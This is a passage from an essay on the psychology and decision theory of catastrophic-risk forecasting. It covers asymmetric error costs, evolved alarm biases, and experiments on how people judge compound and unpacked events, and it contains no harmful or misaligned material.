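We can also state the threshold in terms of the two possible errors. In the example, a false alarm loses 1, and a miss loses 99 more than the precaution would have. For a person who always picks the better option, the general formula in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) reduces to a threshold of $1/(1+z)$, where $z$ is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm.

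| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Probability at which the precaution pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Making a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm lowers the threshold by 40 percentage points, and making it 99 times as bad lowers it by only nine more. So a defender of precaution can justify acting on dangers that probably won't materialise without claiming that the stakes are astronomical. Johnson (2013) applies this reasoning to how strong an earthquake a nuclear plant should withstand, when to act against a state that may be developing nuclear weapons, and how much to invest in cutting carbon emissions.

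The same arithmetic applies to opportunities. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a gamble with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Anyone who accepts it will probably lose money, but it is worth about $99 on average. Unequal costs therefore favour attention to whichever outcome has the larger stakes. They favour attention to *bad* outcomes only if the worst losses are bigger than the best gains, or if effort does more to prevent losses than to secure gains.

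A danger too unlikely to justify the precaution can still be worth investigating. Suppose the probability is 0.5%, half the threshold, and a check costing 0.2 would show for certain whether the danger is real. Doing nothing costs 0.5 on average, and taking the precaution costs 1. Checking first, and taking the precaution only if the danger is real, costs 0.205 on average. This is probably the best argument for studying unlikely catastrophes, but it assumes that the study will be informative. If the probability would stay at 0.5% whatever the result, the 0.2 would be wasted.

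The rule is less useful when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss is ten billion times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is a probability of one in ten billion, and nobody can tell whether the probability of a particular end-of-the-world scenario is above or below that. Almost any precaution then appears worthwhile. Since nobody can afford all of them, we have to compare how much risk each one removes for its cost, which requires knowing which dangers are more probable than others.

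### When the forecast itself should lean

Some forecasts are single quantities, and unequal costs can properly affect those. Suppose that a hospital manager has to forecast how many beds she will need next winter. Each patient without a bed costs the hospital $a$, and each unused bed costs $b$. Adding one more bed to the forecast saves $a$ if demand turns out to be higher than the forecast, and wastes $b$ if it does not. She should keep adding beds until the expected saving equals the expected waste. If $F(f)$ is the probability that demand is no higher than the forecast $f$, this happens when

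$$a\,[1-F(f)] = b\,F(f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(f)=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If each missing bed costs $a$ and each unused bed costs $b$, the forecast with the lowest expected cost is the $a/(a+b)$ quantile of demand, the number of beds that demand has an $a/(a+b)$ chance of not exceeding. This is the median if the two costs are equal and the 90% quantile if a missing bed costs nine times as much as an unused one.

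For instance, suppose an unused bed costs 1, a missing bed costs 9, and she thinks any demand between 0 and 100 beds is equally likely. A forecast of 50 has an expected cost of 125, and a forecast of 90 has an expected cost of 45. She should therefore say 90. Her forecasts will be too high in nine winters out of ten, and over all winters they will exceed demand by 40 beds on average. A critic who compared them with the outcomes would find a strong upward bias, though she has made no mistake and believes that average demand is 50.

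This defence is open to checking. If she is forecasting the 90% quantile, demand should exceed her forecast about one winter in ten. If it exceeds the forecast only one winter in a hundred, the costs she gave do not explain how high her forecasts are. (Economists can run tests of this kind on real forecasts.)

The defence does not extend to probabilities. Even if missing a disaster is much worse than a false alarm, a forecaster is not justified in reporting a 2% chance as 20%. To see why, consider applying the quantile rule to an event, which has only two values, 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose that the penalty is 99 per unit for under-prediction and 1 per unit for over-prediction, and that the event has a 2% chance. Reporting 0.02 then has an expected penalty of 1.96, while reporting 1 has an expected penalty of 0.98, the lowest available. Under this rule, the best "forecast"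 of an event with a 2% chance is therefore 100%. This makes sense as an instruction to take the precaution, which the threshold rule already gave us, but it is absurd as a statement of how likely the event is.

Scoring rules such as the Brier score avoid the problem because they reward people for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$, her expected score on that forecast is

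$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. Any inflation makes her expected score worse, however good her motive.

Inflating the probability also leads to double counting. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100, so it is worth buying only if the probability of the loss is above 10%. The forecaster believes the probability is 2% but reports 20% to allow for the severity of the loss. Her client, who already knows how severe it would be, multiplies 20% by 100 and pays for the precaution. He has spent 10 to avert an expected loss of 2. A client with different costs would need a different adjustment, and neither client can undo hers without knowing that she made it. If she reports 2%, each client can apply his own threshold.

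The inspector also doesn't have to exaggerate to get the landlord's attention. He could say that the chance is one in fifty and that the new wiring would pay for itself even at one in a hundred.

### Evolved alarms

Some psychologists think the mind evolved to favour the less harmful of two possible errors. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, point out that a person judging an uncertain situation can't minimise false alarms and misses at the same time, because reducing one increases the other. Engineers set fire alarms to go off too easily because a missed fire is worse than a false alarm. If one error was regularly worse for our ancestors than its opposite, natural selection should have favoured minds that make the less harmful error more often, even if they make more errors in total.

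Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies a related argument to the body's defences. Pain, cough, vomiting and anxiety usually do little harm compared with what they may prevent, so a well-regulated body will often produce them when nothing is wrong. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* cites the safety of painkillers as evidence that much pain is unnecessary. Nesse adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without any loss of safety. For example, a person who can tell snakes from sticks more reliably can safely jump less often.

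Haselton and Buss's theory predicts optimistic errors as well as pessimistic ones, depending on which mistake was more harmful to our ancestors. Their main examples concern courtship. They argue that a missed sexual opportunity harmed ancestral men more than a rebuff did, so men should overestimate women's interest. They also argue that trusting a man who then left harmed ancestral women more than doubting a faithful one, so women should underestimate men's commitment.

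In their first study, 217 undergraduates rated statements on a seven-point scale. Women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on average, and men rated it at 3.96. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show who was right, because women's ratings were compared with men's ratings of other men. Men also saw more sexual interest than women did in behaviour such as smiling at a party, with averages of 3.70 and 3.39. But they did so whether a man or a woman was smiling, which would also fit a general tendency among men to see sexual interest in anyone's behaviour. A second study, with 289 participants, again found that women underestimated men's commitment.

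McKay and Efferson think that error management theorists often confuse biased action with biased belief. They imagine a film star who will approach a woman if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she will welcome it. If he correctly believes that 2% of women would, he approaches every woman he meets and is slapped 98% of the time. His estimate is accurate, though an onlooker might think he overrates his charms. Frequent coughing likewise shows that a cough does little harm compared with disease, without showing that the body has misjudged the evidence of disease.

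McKay and Efferson make the same point about judging when an approaching object will arrive. Expecting it too early is better than expecting it too late, but it is better still to estimate the time accurately and move early, because a person can then choose how much margin to leave. A distorted belief is an advantage only if the mind cannot form an accurate one, perhaps because the necessary brain tissue would use too much energy. They say that the theory needs this extra assumption, which its proponents had not stated.

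Actions are also poor evidence of what people believe. Someone who pays 1 for a precaution may think there is a 2% chance of losing 100 or a 20% chance of losing 10, and may be right or wrong about either figure. This is one more reason to doubt Bailey's attempt to infer a probability of bioterrorism from the federal budget.

Efferson and colleagues later tried to separate the two mechanisms. In their model, people receive signals about which of two situations they are in, and a biased person sometimes misreads a reassuring signal as an alarming one. Unequal costs of error changed people's choices regardless of how they had formed their beliefs. Misreading signals also distorted beliefs, but unless the bias was strong, beliefs still tended to move towards the truth as evidence accumulated. In the accompanying experiment, unequal payoffs changed what participants chose, but a cue meant to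 trigger an evolved bias towards seeing hidden agents behind events had no detectable effect. This result favours the simpler explanation that people respond to the costs they face, though it can't rule out evolved biases in general, since the one cue tested may not have triggered the bias.

McKay and Dennett surveyed false beliefs that evolution might have favoured for their own sake, excluding cases in which people merely act cautiously. They concluded that only positive illusions qualified. These are unduly favourable beliefs about oneself and one's prospects, so if they are right, the best example of an evolved false belief is a form of optimism.

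### Imagining a few outcomes out of many

*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) proposes a different reason why a sensible mind might overestimate disasters. To evaluate an action properly, a person would have to multiply the probability $p(o)$ of every possible outcome $o$ by its utility $u(o)$, a number for how good or bad the outcome is, and add up the results. Most real decisions have far too many outcomes for this, so Lieder and colleagues assume that people imagine a few and judge from those.

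The obvious way to judge a gamble is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability and average their values. This gives the right answer if the person imagines enough outcomes, but does badly with only a few. In their first example, a player of Russian roulette has a five in six chance of a thrill worth 1 and a one in six chance of death, worth minus a billion. Someone using this method would have to imagine 51 outcomes to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of imagining the disaster even once.

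A better method is to imagine important outcomes more often than they occur and then give each of them less weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Lieder and colleagues show that the most reliable estimates come from imagining each outcome with a frequency proportional to

$$p(o)\times\left|\Delta u(o)-E[\Delta u]\right|$$

where $\Delta u(o)$ is how much better or worse the action leaves the person if $o$ happens, and $E[\Delta u]$ is the average over all outcomes. Nobody can know that average before working it out, so the mind has to substitute a guess, such as zero or the average from past decisions. They call the resulting method utility-weighted sampling. In Russian roulette, it makes death the first thing the player imagines more than 99.99% of the time, so one imagined outcome is enough for him to refuse.

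Because he imagined only death, the player values the game at minus a billion, about six times worse than its true value. He still makes the right decision, and he would have decided less well with a method that was unbiased on average.

He also infers the wrong frequencies. Consider a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 9 and a 90% chance of gaining 1, which is worth nothing on average. A person imagines the two outcomes equally often, because $0.1\times 9 = 0.9\times 1$, and the mind corrects for this by giving each imagined loss a ninth of the weight of each imagined gain. But someone who imagines only one outcome has no other outcome to weigh it against, and concludes that the loss is either certain or impossible.

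| Outcomes imagined | Average estimate of the chance of loss | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 17% | 10% |

The overestimate shrinks as the person imagines more outcomes. The overestimate would be the same if the rare outcome were a gain of 9 and the common one a loss of 1, so the model also implies that people overestimate their chance of a windfall. Lieder and colleagues use the model to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

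They tested the prediction about frequencies by asking 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. After dropping 22 people who failed attention checks, they found a moderate rank correlation of 0.46 between how extreme an event seemed and how much people overestimated its frequency. The average estimate was more than 150 times the true figure for murder and about ten times for suicide, while people slightly underestimated how common headaches and traffic tickets were. However, people did not overestimate the frequency of serious illness or injury, even though they rated it as very extreme.

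In that experiment the extreme events were mostly rare, and people tend to overestimate rare events of any kind. Lieder and colleagues therefore also used an earlier experiment by other researchers in which extreme and unremarkable outcomes were equally common. Participants repeatedly chose between doors, including a risky one that gave them 40 points or nothing with equal probability and another that took away 40 points or nothing. They overestimated how often they had won or lost 40 points, compared with how often they had got nothing, and the 40-point outcomes more often came to mind first. This is better evidence that people overestimate how often an outcome occurs because it is extreme, and the effect again applies to gains as well as losses.

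Lieder and colleagues say only that people's biases could be a rational use of limited resources. Nobody has independently measured how much effort it takes to imagine an outcome. If it takes very little, a rational person would imagine more outcomes and be less biased than people are.

For long-range forecasting, the model gives sceptics a reason to expect that vivid catastrophes will receive probabilities that are too high, and gives defenders an explanation of why availability might have been useful. But the defence works best for someone who has to decide in seconds. A researcher who spends months on one probability, with written notes and statistics, can consider many more outcomes and has less excuse for the error. If she then multiplies her inflated probability by the size of the loss, she counts the loss twice, as the client of the exaggerating forecaster did.

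### Irreversible choices and risky precautions

Some writers think the permanence of extinction strengthens the case for caution beyond what the size of the loss implies. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that when a decision can't be reversed and we may learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own.

Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth 10. The valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or 16, so it is worth 8 on average, less than the dam. Suppose also that a survey next year will settle what the valley is worth, and that a year's delay costs 1. If the government waits, it will keep the valley if it is worth 16 and build the dam otherwise, which is worth 13 on average, or 12 after the cost of delay. Waiting is therefore better than building now by 2, even though the chance that the valley is valuable is still 50%.

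The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the information the survey provides. Without the survey, waiting would turn a project worth 10 into one worth 9. So someone who wants to delay a dangerous technology on these grounds should be able to say what people will learn in the meantime. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a new drug is held back.

The philosopher Hans Jonas went further and held that when the stakes are high enough, we should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one. As advice on what to do, this resembles a very low threshold for precaution, although unlike the threshold rule, it sets no limit on how burdensome a precaution can be. It would be a mistake to use Jonas's rule to decide what to believe, because a forecast isn't more likely to be accurate just because it is more frightening.

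The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. We can add them to the calculation. If a precaution has a probability $r$ of causing its own loss of $M$, it pays only when

$$pL > C + rM$$

With the original figures, a 2% chance of losing 100 justified spending 1 on a precaution. If the precaution also has a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 300, its expected cost rises to 2.5, which is more than the expected loss of 2 it was meant to prevent, and it is no longer worth taking. Thorstad's example of a device that can push asteroids towards the Earth as well as away from it has this structure.

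Sunstein's objection is a particular problem for Jonas. If both the technology and the attempt to stop it have a catastrophic worst case, giving priority to the bad prognosis counts against both and leaves us with no way to choose. A follower of Jonas could reply that extinction should outrank lesser harms. That would help when a precaution threatens only money or convenience, but not when abandoning a technology would remove our defence against another route to extinction. But the objection doesn't show that people take too many precautions. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on the probability and severity of the risks on both sides, and often it still will be.

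### What attention costs

The argument so far has assumed that attention to a danger takes little time or effort, but a person who spends a year on one danger can't spend that year on anything else. If she neglects an opportunity as a result, the lost benefit counts against her caution. Suppose there is a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 2% chance of gaining 100, and a month's work would either halve the first chance or raise the second to 3%. Either use of the month is worth 1 on average. When the stakes and the scope for improvement are equal, she has no reason to work on the danger rather than the opportunity.

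The case for giving more attention to risks than to opportunities is stronger when a loss would also destroy later opportunities. An investor who misses a chance to double his money can look for another, unless he has lost everything. Extinction is the extreme case. The argument applies much less to setbacks from which people recover. Some missed opportunities are also permanent for the people they would have saved.

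Biology offers a rough parallel, because both too little and too much alarm appear to do harm. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people with low anxiety-proneness survive less well than those in the middle of the range, partly because they have more accidents as young adults. *The evolution of personality disorders* describes how an overactive alarm system wastes energy, interferes with other activities and damages the body over time.

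False alarms also do more harm when people react to one another's. In a model of group decisions, *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* finds that individuals in large groups should avoid a strong initial leaning towards the safer error. Such leanings would often start a false information cascade, in which people take each other's reactions as evidence and the whole group reacts to a false alarm. Forecasters who read each other's work could inflate probabilities in a similar way. If five forecasters in turn each double the estimate they hear, to be safe, a 2% risk becomes 64%.

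## Experiments on how people judge compound events

Most people judge the chance of a disaster by feel, and hardly anyone uses the formulas for "all of these" and "at least one of these". Psychologists have been testing the accuracy of these judgments since the early 1970s. Some experiments suggest that people underestimate dangers with many possible causes, while others suggest that they overestimate a danger once somebody lists its causes.

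### Bets on marbles

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman describe three of these gambles in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In each, the player draws marbles from a bag and puts the marble back after every draw.

| Bet | How to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Draw a red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
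| Conjunctive | Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Disjunctive | Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

A clear majority preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one, and a majority preferred the simple bet to the disjunctive one. In both comparisons, most people chose the bet they were less likely to win.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, which means starting from some number and adjusting it too little. In one demonstration, a wheel of fortune produced a number and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65. In another, students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median answer was 2,250 when the sequence began with eight and 512 when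 it began with one. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted the result too little.

In Bar-Hillel's conjunctive bet, the natural starting point is the 90% chance of success on each draw. People lower it, but not all the way to 48%. In the disjunctive bet they start from 10% and don't raise it enough.

Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people will be too confident in plans and underestimate the chance that a complex system fails. A plan with ten steps, each 95% likely to succeed, has only a 60% chance of succeeding if the steps are independent. A machine with a hundred essential parts, each with a 0.5% chance of failing, has a 39% chance of breaking down. Someone who starts from 95% or 0.5% and adjusts too little will feel safe in both cases. If a good future resembles the plan and disaster resembles the breakdown, ordinary intuition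 about the future is too optimistic, and a forecaster who seems gloomy to everyone else may have calculated the probabilities correctly.

This argument depends on the structure of the event, however, and the bias is the same whether the event is good or bad. Pinker thinks a bioterrorist plot needs many things to go right for the plotters. If so, anchoring would make people *overestimate* its chance of success. It would also make them underestimate their chance of being rescued from a disaster when any one of several things could save them. A defender of pessimism can use Bar-Hillel's result only after showing that the disaster is mainly disjunctive.

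We can also learn little from her bets about the size of the error, because a wrong choice lowered a player's chance of winning by only two percentage points. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured the error directly. They showed 29 students in Basel five boxes on a screen, each with its own mixture of solid and striped marbles, and let them watch forty draws from every box. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a certain kind of marble from one box, and the chance of drawing certain kinds from two boxes at once. On average they overestimated the chances of single draws by 3 percentage points and of double draws by 18. After watching forty more draws from each box, they ranked the chances of the double draws more accurately but still overestimated them by 17 points.

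Most of the students seem to have averaged the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. With a 50% draw and an 80% draw, the right answer is 40%, but an average that gives four-fifths of the weight to the lower figure is 56%. An average can never fall below the lower of the two figures, so people who judge this way will keep overestimating conjunctions however well they know the boxes. In a second experiment, students who had a memory aid for the single probabilities overestimated less, and their answers came closer to multiplication.

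This helps reconcile Bar-Hillel's finding with complaints about the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes long chains of conditions look too *improbable*. Her subjects knew that each draw had a 90% chance of success but combined the draws incorrectly. Silver multiplied his six stages correctly but gave each one too low a probability. Writing the calculation down removes the error in combining probabilities but doesn't correct estimates that are too low.

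### Listing the possibilities

Outside the laboratory, people usually have no stated odds to combine and must think of the possibilities themselves. Tversky and Koehler (1994) studied such judgements in *Support Theory*. One group of subjects estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. Other subjects judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates totalled 73%, although these three categories together make up all natural causes.

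Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Every description has some amount of support, $s$, which is the strength of the evidence that a person can think of for it. The judged probability of description $A$ rather than its alternative $B$ is then

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

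People usually judge an event more likely when a list of specific possibilities replaces its general description, a change psychologists call unpacking. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, explain that the list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and that it draws more attention to those they would have remembered anyway. In an experiment they cite about a criminal trial, people who judged the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" gave a higher figure than people who judged the chance that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, perhaps because few of the second group thought of a hung jury.

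Suppose someone gives "disaster" a support of 20 and "no disaster" a support of 80, so she puts the probability of disaster at 20%. If reading a list of possible disasters doubles her support for "disaster" to 40, her estimate rises to 40/120, or 33%. If she instead reads a list of ways humanity could stay safe, and it doubles her support for "no disaster" to 160, her estimate falls to 20/180, or 11%. If she reads both lists, her estimate is 40/200, or 20%.

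The theory therefore predicts that unpacking an outcome raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it. It also predicts that people's estimates will add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities, but to more than 100% when there are three or more. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed these predictions and found that the excess was smaller when people estimated a frequency, such as how many deaths in a hundred, than when they estimated a probability.

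Unpacking also makes good outcomes seem more likely. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians brief descriptions of patients, and listing the ways a patient might survive made survival seem more likely. Unpacking can explain why a reader of books about catastrophe gives catastrophe a high probability, but only because she has not read equally detailed books about how things might turn out well.

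Unpacking doesn't always make an estimate less accurate, either. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces American mortality figures in which diseases account for about 92% of deaths. If the proportion was similar when Tversky and Koehler ran their experiment, the unpacked total of 73% was much closer to the truth than the 58%. But accidents, murder and suicide made up only about 8% of deaths, so raising people's estimate for those by listing them would have made it less accurate. The experiment shows that people's answers are inconsistent, and we need outside evidence to tell which answer is better.

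### The car that would not start

Engineers list possible failures in fault trees, diagrams that divide a breakdown into branches for its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how people use one. The researchers told students that drivers are sometimes delayed because a car fails to start, and asked how many of every 100 such delays each cause was responsible for. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine, mischief and "all other problems".

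Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 26 saw a tree without those for the battery, the fuel system and the engine. The instructions for the short trees warned that the categories probably didn't cover everything. If students had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved the whole share of the missing branches into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report that the students didn't do this. They also report results for a group of professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

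| Group | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first short tree | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, second short tree | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, first short tree | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who saw the first short tree moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other" and spread the rest over the three causes they could see. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share on the same tree. Experience apparently helped, though there were only 29 mechanics, and they still didn't move most of the missing share into "other".

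These answers are shares of a fixed total of 100 delays, so they can't show whether a short list makes failure itself seem less likely. In a second study, people who saw a short tree did judge a car less likely to fail to start, from all causes together, than people who saw the full tree. This is the most worrying result of the series for long-run forecasting, because someone who forgets several ways a disaster could happen will probably also underestimate its total probability.

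The omission may have had causes besides forgetfulness. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations. A student may not think of the ignition at all (availability), may think of it but be unsure whether it belongs under "engine" or "other" (ambiguity), or may trust the people who drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Such trust would be a sensible way to read an expert's diagram, but it would make the reader dependent on how complete the expert's list was.

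Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when its branch was presented as two branches. This supports the suspicion that a forecaster can make a danger look larger by dividing it up. But adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. A long, detailed account of what could go wrong may therefore raise people's estimates less than its critics fear, as long as the main headings stay the same.

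The researchers compared people's answers with one another, not with repair-shop records. So the experiment shows that people neglect what is missing from a list, but it doesn't show whether the full tree led to accurate estimates.

### When a list lowers the estimate

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming examples of a category can lower people's probability estimates, the opposite of what support theory predicts. They compared questions about a general category, such as whether a businessman does business with a European country, with questions that named a few members and added "or some other European country". Naming typical examples made no difference, but when the examples were untypical, people gave lower estimates than they gave for the general description.

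Their explanation is that people understand both kinds of description too narrowly. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of typical diseases, while someone who reads "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" thinks mainly of the three listed and hardly considers the more common causes of death that "any other disease" covers. The examples replace the diseases the reader would otherwise have thought of, whereas support theory assumes that they add to them. An untypical example can also raise the estimate, if people find more evidence for it than for the typical cases it replaces.

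The variety of the examples also matters. In four experiments with 1,115 people in total, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people gave higher probability estimates overall for lists of varied examples than for lists of similar ones. In one question, people estimated the chance that an Italian businessman would travel to a European city next month. Some read a list of similar examples, "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", and others read a varied list, "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". In their pilot study, with twelve such questions, the average estimate for descriptions with no examples fell between the averages for the two kinds of list.

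In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe conditions in which people's separate estimates for all the possible outcomes can also be too low, adding up to less than 100%. They think whether the total is above or below 100% depends on how much supporting evidence people look for when they judge each outcome.

If these findings carry over to catastrophes, asking about "extinction from an asteroid, a supervolcano, or any other cause" could produce a lower estimate than asking about extinction alone, because people would think of natural dangers rather than war and new technology. A list that ranged from asteroids to engineered viruses would probably produce a higher estimate. Naming a few very different dangers would then frighten an audience more than naming many similar ones.

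### Why the errors point in different directions

In the earlier example, a disaster can happen through ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, so its true probability is about 18%. A person who is told the number of routes and their odds, then asked for the total, will probably start from 2% and adjust upward too little, as Bar-Hillel's subjects did. A second person is told nothing about the odds and asked to judge each route separately. If she gives each one 4%, which may not feel very different from 2%, the total comes to 34%. A third person, who hears only the word "disaster", may think of three of the routes and forget the rest.

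All three forecasters are judging the same disaster, but the first errs in combining probabilities, the second in choosing them, and the third in thinking of what to include. Bar-Hillel's evidence that people underestimate disjunctive events is therefore compatible with Tversky and Koehler's evidence that the probabilities people give the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give the whole. To predict which way a forecaster will err, we have to know whether she started with probabilities to combine or had to imagine the possibilities herself, and, if she had a list, what was on it.

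Tversky and Kahneman report another experiment in which the direction of people's error depended on how the question was asked. They asked one group to consider 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking, and to name a figure for each so high, or so low, that they thought the true value had only a 10% chance of lying beyond it. The true value lay beyond it 24% of the time. A second group received the first group's median figures and judged the chance that the true value lay beyond them. Their average estimate was 34%, but the actual rate was 26%.

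The first group's answers implied too low a probability for extreme values and the second group's implied too high a probability, although both groups were judging the same quantities. Similarly, a forecaster asked for the death toll that the worst pandemic of the century has a 10% chance of exceeding may name too low a number. Someone else who is given that number and asked how likely a pandemic is to exceed it may give too high a probability. An observer who saw only one of these answers could easily attribute the effect of the question to the forecaster's temperament.

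### Random errors of memory

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offer a simpler account of several of these biases. They suggest that people follow the rules of probability but have unreliable memories. In their model, a person estimates how likely an event is by going through the episodes she remembers and counting those in which it happened. For each episode there is a small chance $d$ that she misreads it, either by counting an event that did not happen or by missing one that did. If the event happened in a proportion $P$ of the episodes, her average estimate will be

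$$P(1-d) + (1-P)d = P + d(1-2P)$$

Her mistakes are equally likely in both directions, but their effects do not cancel. When an event is rare, most episodes lack it, so she wrongly counts it more often than she misses it. If $d$ is 5%, her average estimate will be 5.9% for an event with a true frequency of 1%, 50% for one with a frequency of 50%, and 94.1% for one with a frequency of 99%.

The model also explains why the parts add up to more than the whole. If an event consists of $n$ parts that cannot happen together, each part's estimate includes its own dose of error, and the estimates exceed the estimate for the whole by

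$$(n-1)d$$

on average. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment the three parts of "natural causes" exceeded the whole by 15 percentage points, which would require a $d$ of 7.5%. A much lower rate can still matter when the list is long. With thirty separate dangers and a $d$ of only 0.5%, the total would come out 14.5 points higher than the answer to a single question about all of them. This would be one source of the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy.

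When one of two possibilities must be true, the model implies that the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 100% on average. Costello and Watts say that Tversky and Koehler, who also found this total, had to add a special assumption to explain it.

Costello and Watts tested the model with a combination of estimates in which the errors should disappear. For any two events $A$ and $B$, probability theory requires that

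$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

Random misreading biases all four estimates, but the sum adds two of them and subtracts the other two, so the biases should cancel. In the researchers' experiments, this sum averaged strikingly close to zero. They argue that if people relied on rules of thumb, there would be no reason for the separate errors to cancel so neatly.

However, random error doesn't explain everything. It pulls estimates towards 50% but not past it, so on average people should still rank a 48% bet below a 50% one. Most of Bar-Hillel's subjects ranked the 48% bet higher, though the model may not apply to them because they had no need to search their memories. Nilsson and colleagues also tested whether random error made people rate two draws together as likelier than one of the draws alone. If it did, the students whose answers varied most should have made this mistake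 most often, but the correlation was close to zero. With fewer than thirty students, this is not strong evidence, and the test was aimed at an earlier version of the theory, but the result fits the view that many of the students were averaging.

The model is awkward for both sides of the dispute over pessimism. It predicts that people will overestimate rare disasters, as sceptics suspect, but that they will overestimate rare triumphs by just as much, even if they have no special fear of disaster.

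### From marbles and cars to the long-run future

The marble experiments apply mainly to people who judge by intuition. A player knows the chance of each draw and knows that the draws are independent, whereas a forecaster of the next century has to guess the chances and can seldom assume independence. But a forecaster who writes down her probabilities and multiplies them does not rely on intuition to combine them. Carlsmith may have given his premises the wrong probabilities, but anchoring on a single premise is unlikely to have distorted his 5%. His readers are more prone to anchoring. Someone who hears that there are ten small routes to disaster, and knows the odds of each but does no arithmetic, will probably underestimate the total risk.

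If a forecaster does not know the odds, the fault-tree study and support theory are better guides, and they give some support to the worry that long lists make danger seem greater than it is. The risk of exaggeration seems greatest when the forecaster assigns a separate number to every item and combines them. It seems smaller when someone only reads a detailed list, because extra detail barely changed people's view of the car, and a badly chosen list may even reassure the reader.

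Overlooking what a list leaves out probably matters more for the distant future than for cars. The mechanics had spent years diagnosing cars that wouldn't start and could have listed all the causes, but nobody has a complete list of the ways civilisation could end. Even engineers who study one machine overlook ways it can fail. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were not kept apart. We can't infer from these examples how often experts overlook something, because the researchers selected cases of failure. But the examples do show that a careful analysis can miss a possible cause of failure, or treat safeguards as independent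 when one accident can disable several of them.

A forecaster could therefore overestimate the dangers on her list and underestimate those missing from it, and these experiments don't show which error would be larger. She could at least test how much her method's results depend on the way the question is asked. One group of people could estimate the chance of catastrophe from a single question, a second could judge a list of catastrophes, and a third could judge a list of the ways humanity might come through safely. If the answers ranged from 5% to 30%, it would be unwise to trust any of them to within a few percentage points. The groups need to be different people, because someone who restates his own argument, as Carlsmith did, already knows the answer he reached the first time.

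Extinction also differs from the events in these experiments in that nobody remembers an instance of it. In Costello and Watts's model, an event that appears in none of a person's memories gets an average estimate of exactly $d$, so the whole estimate is error. But forecasters of extinction argue from mechanisms and from smaller disasters such as wars and pandemics, rather than by counting past extinctions, and which mechanisms and disasters come to mind depends a good deal on what they have lived through, read and watched.

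## Studies of memory, news and stories as sources of pessimism

Sceptics who blame pessimism on availability usually think that news and films make disasters too easy to recall. Psychologists have good evidence that the news over-reports dramatic dangers, but surprisingly weak evidence that people's estimates of those dangers follow the coverage.
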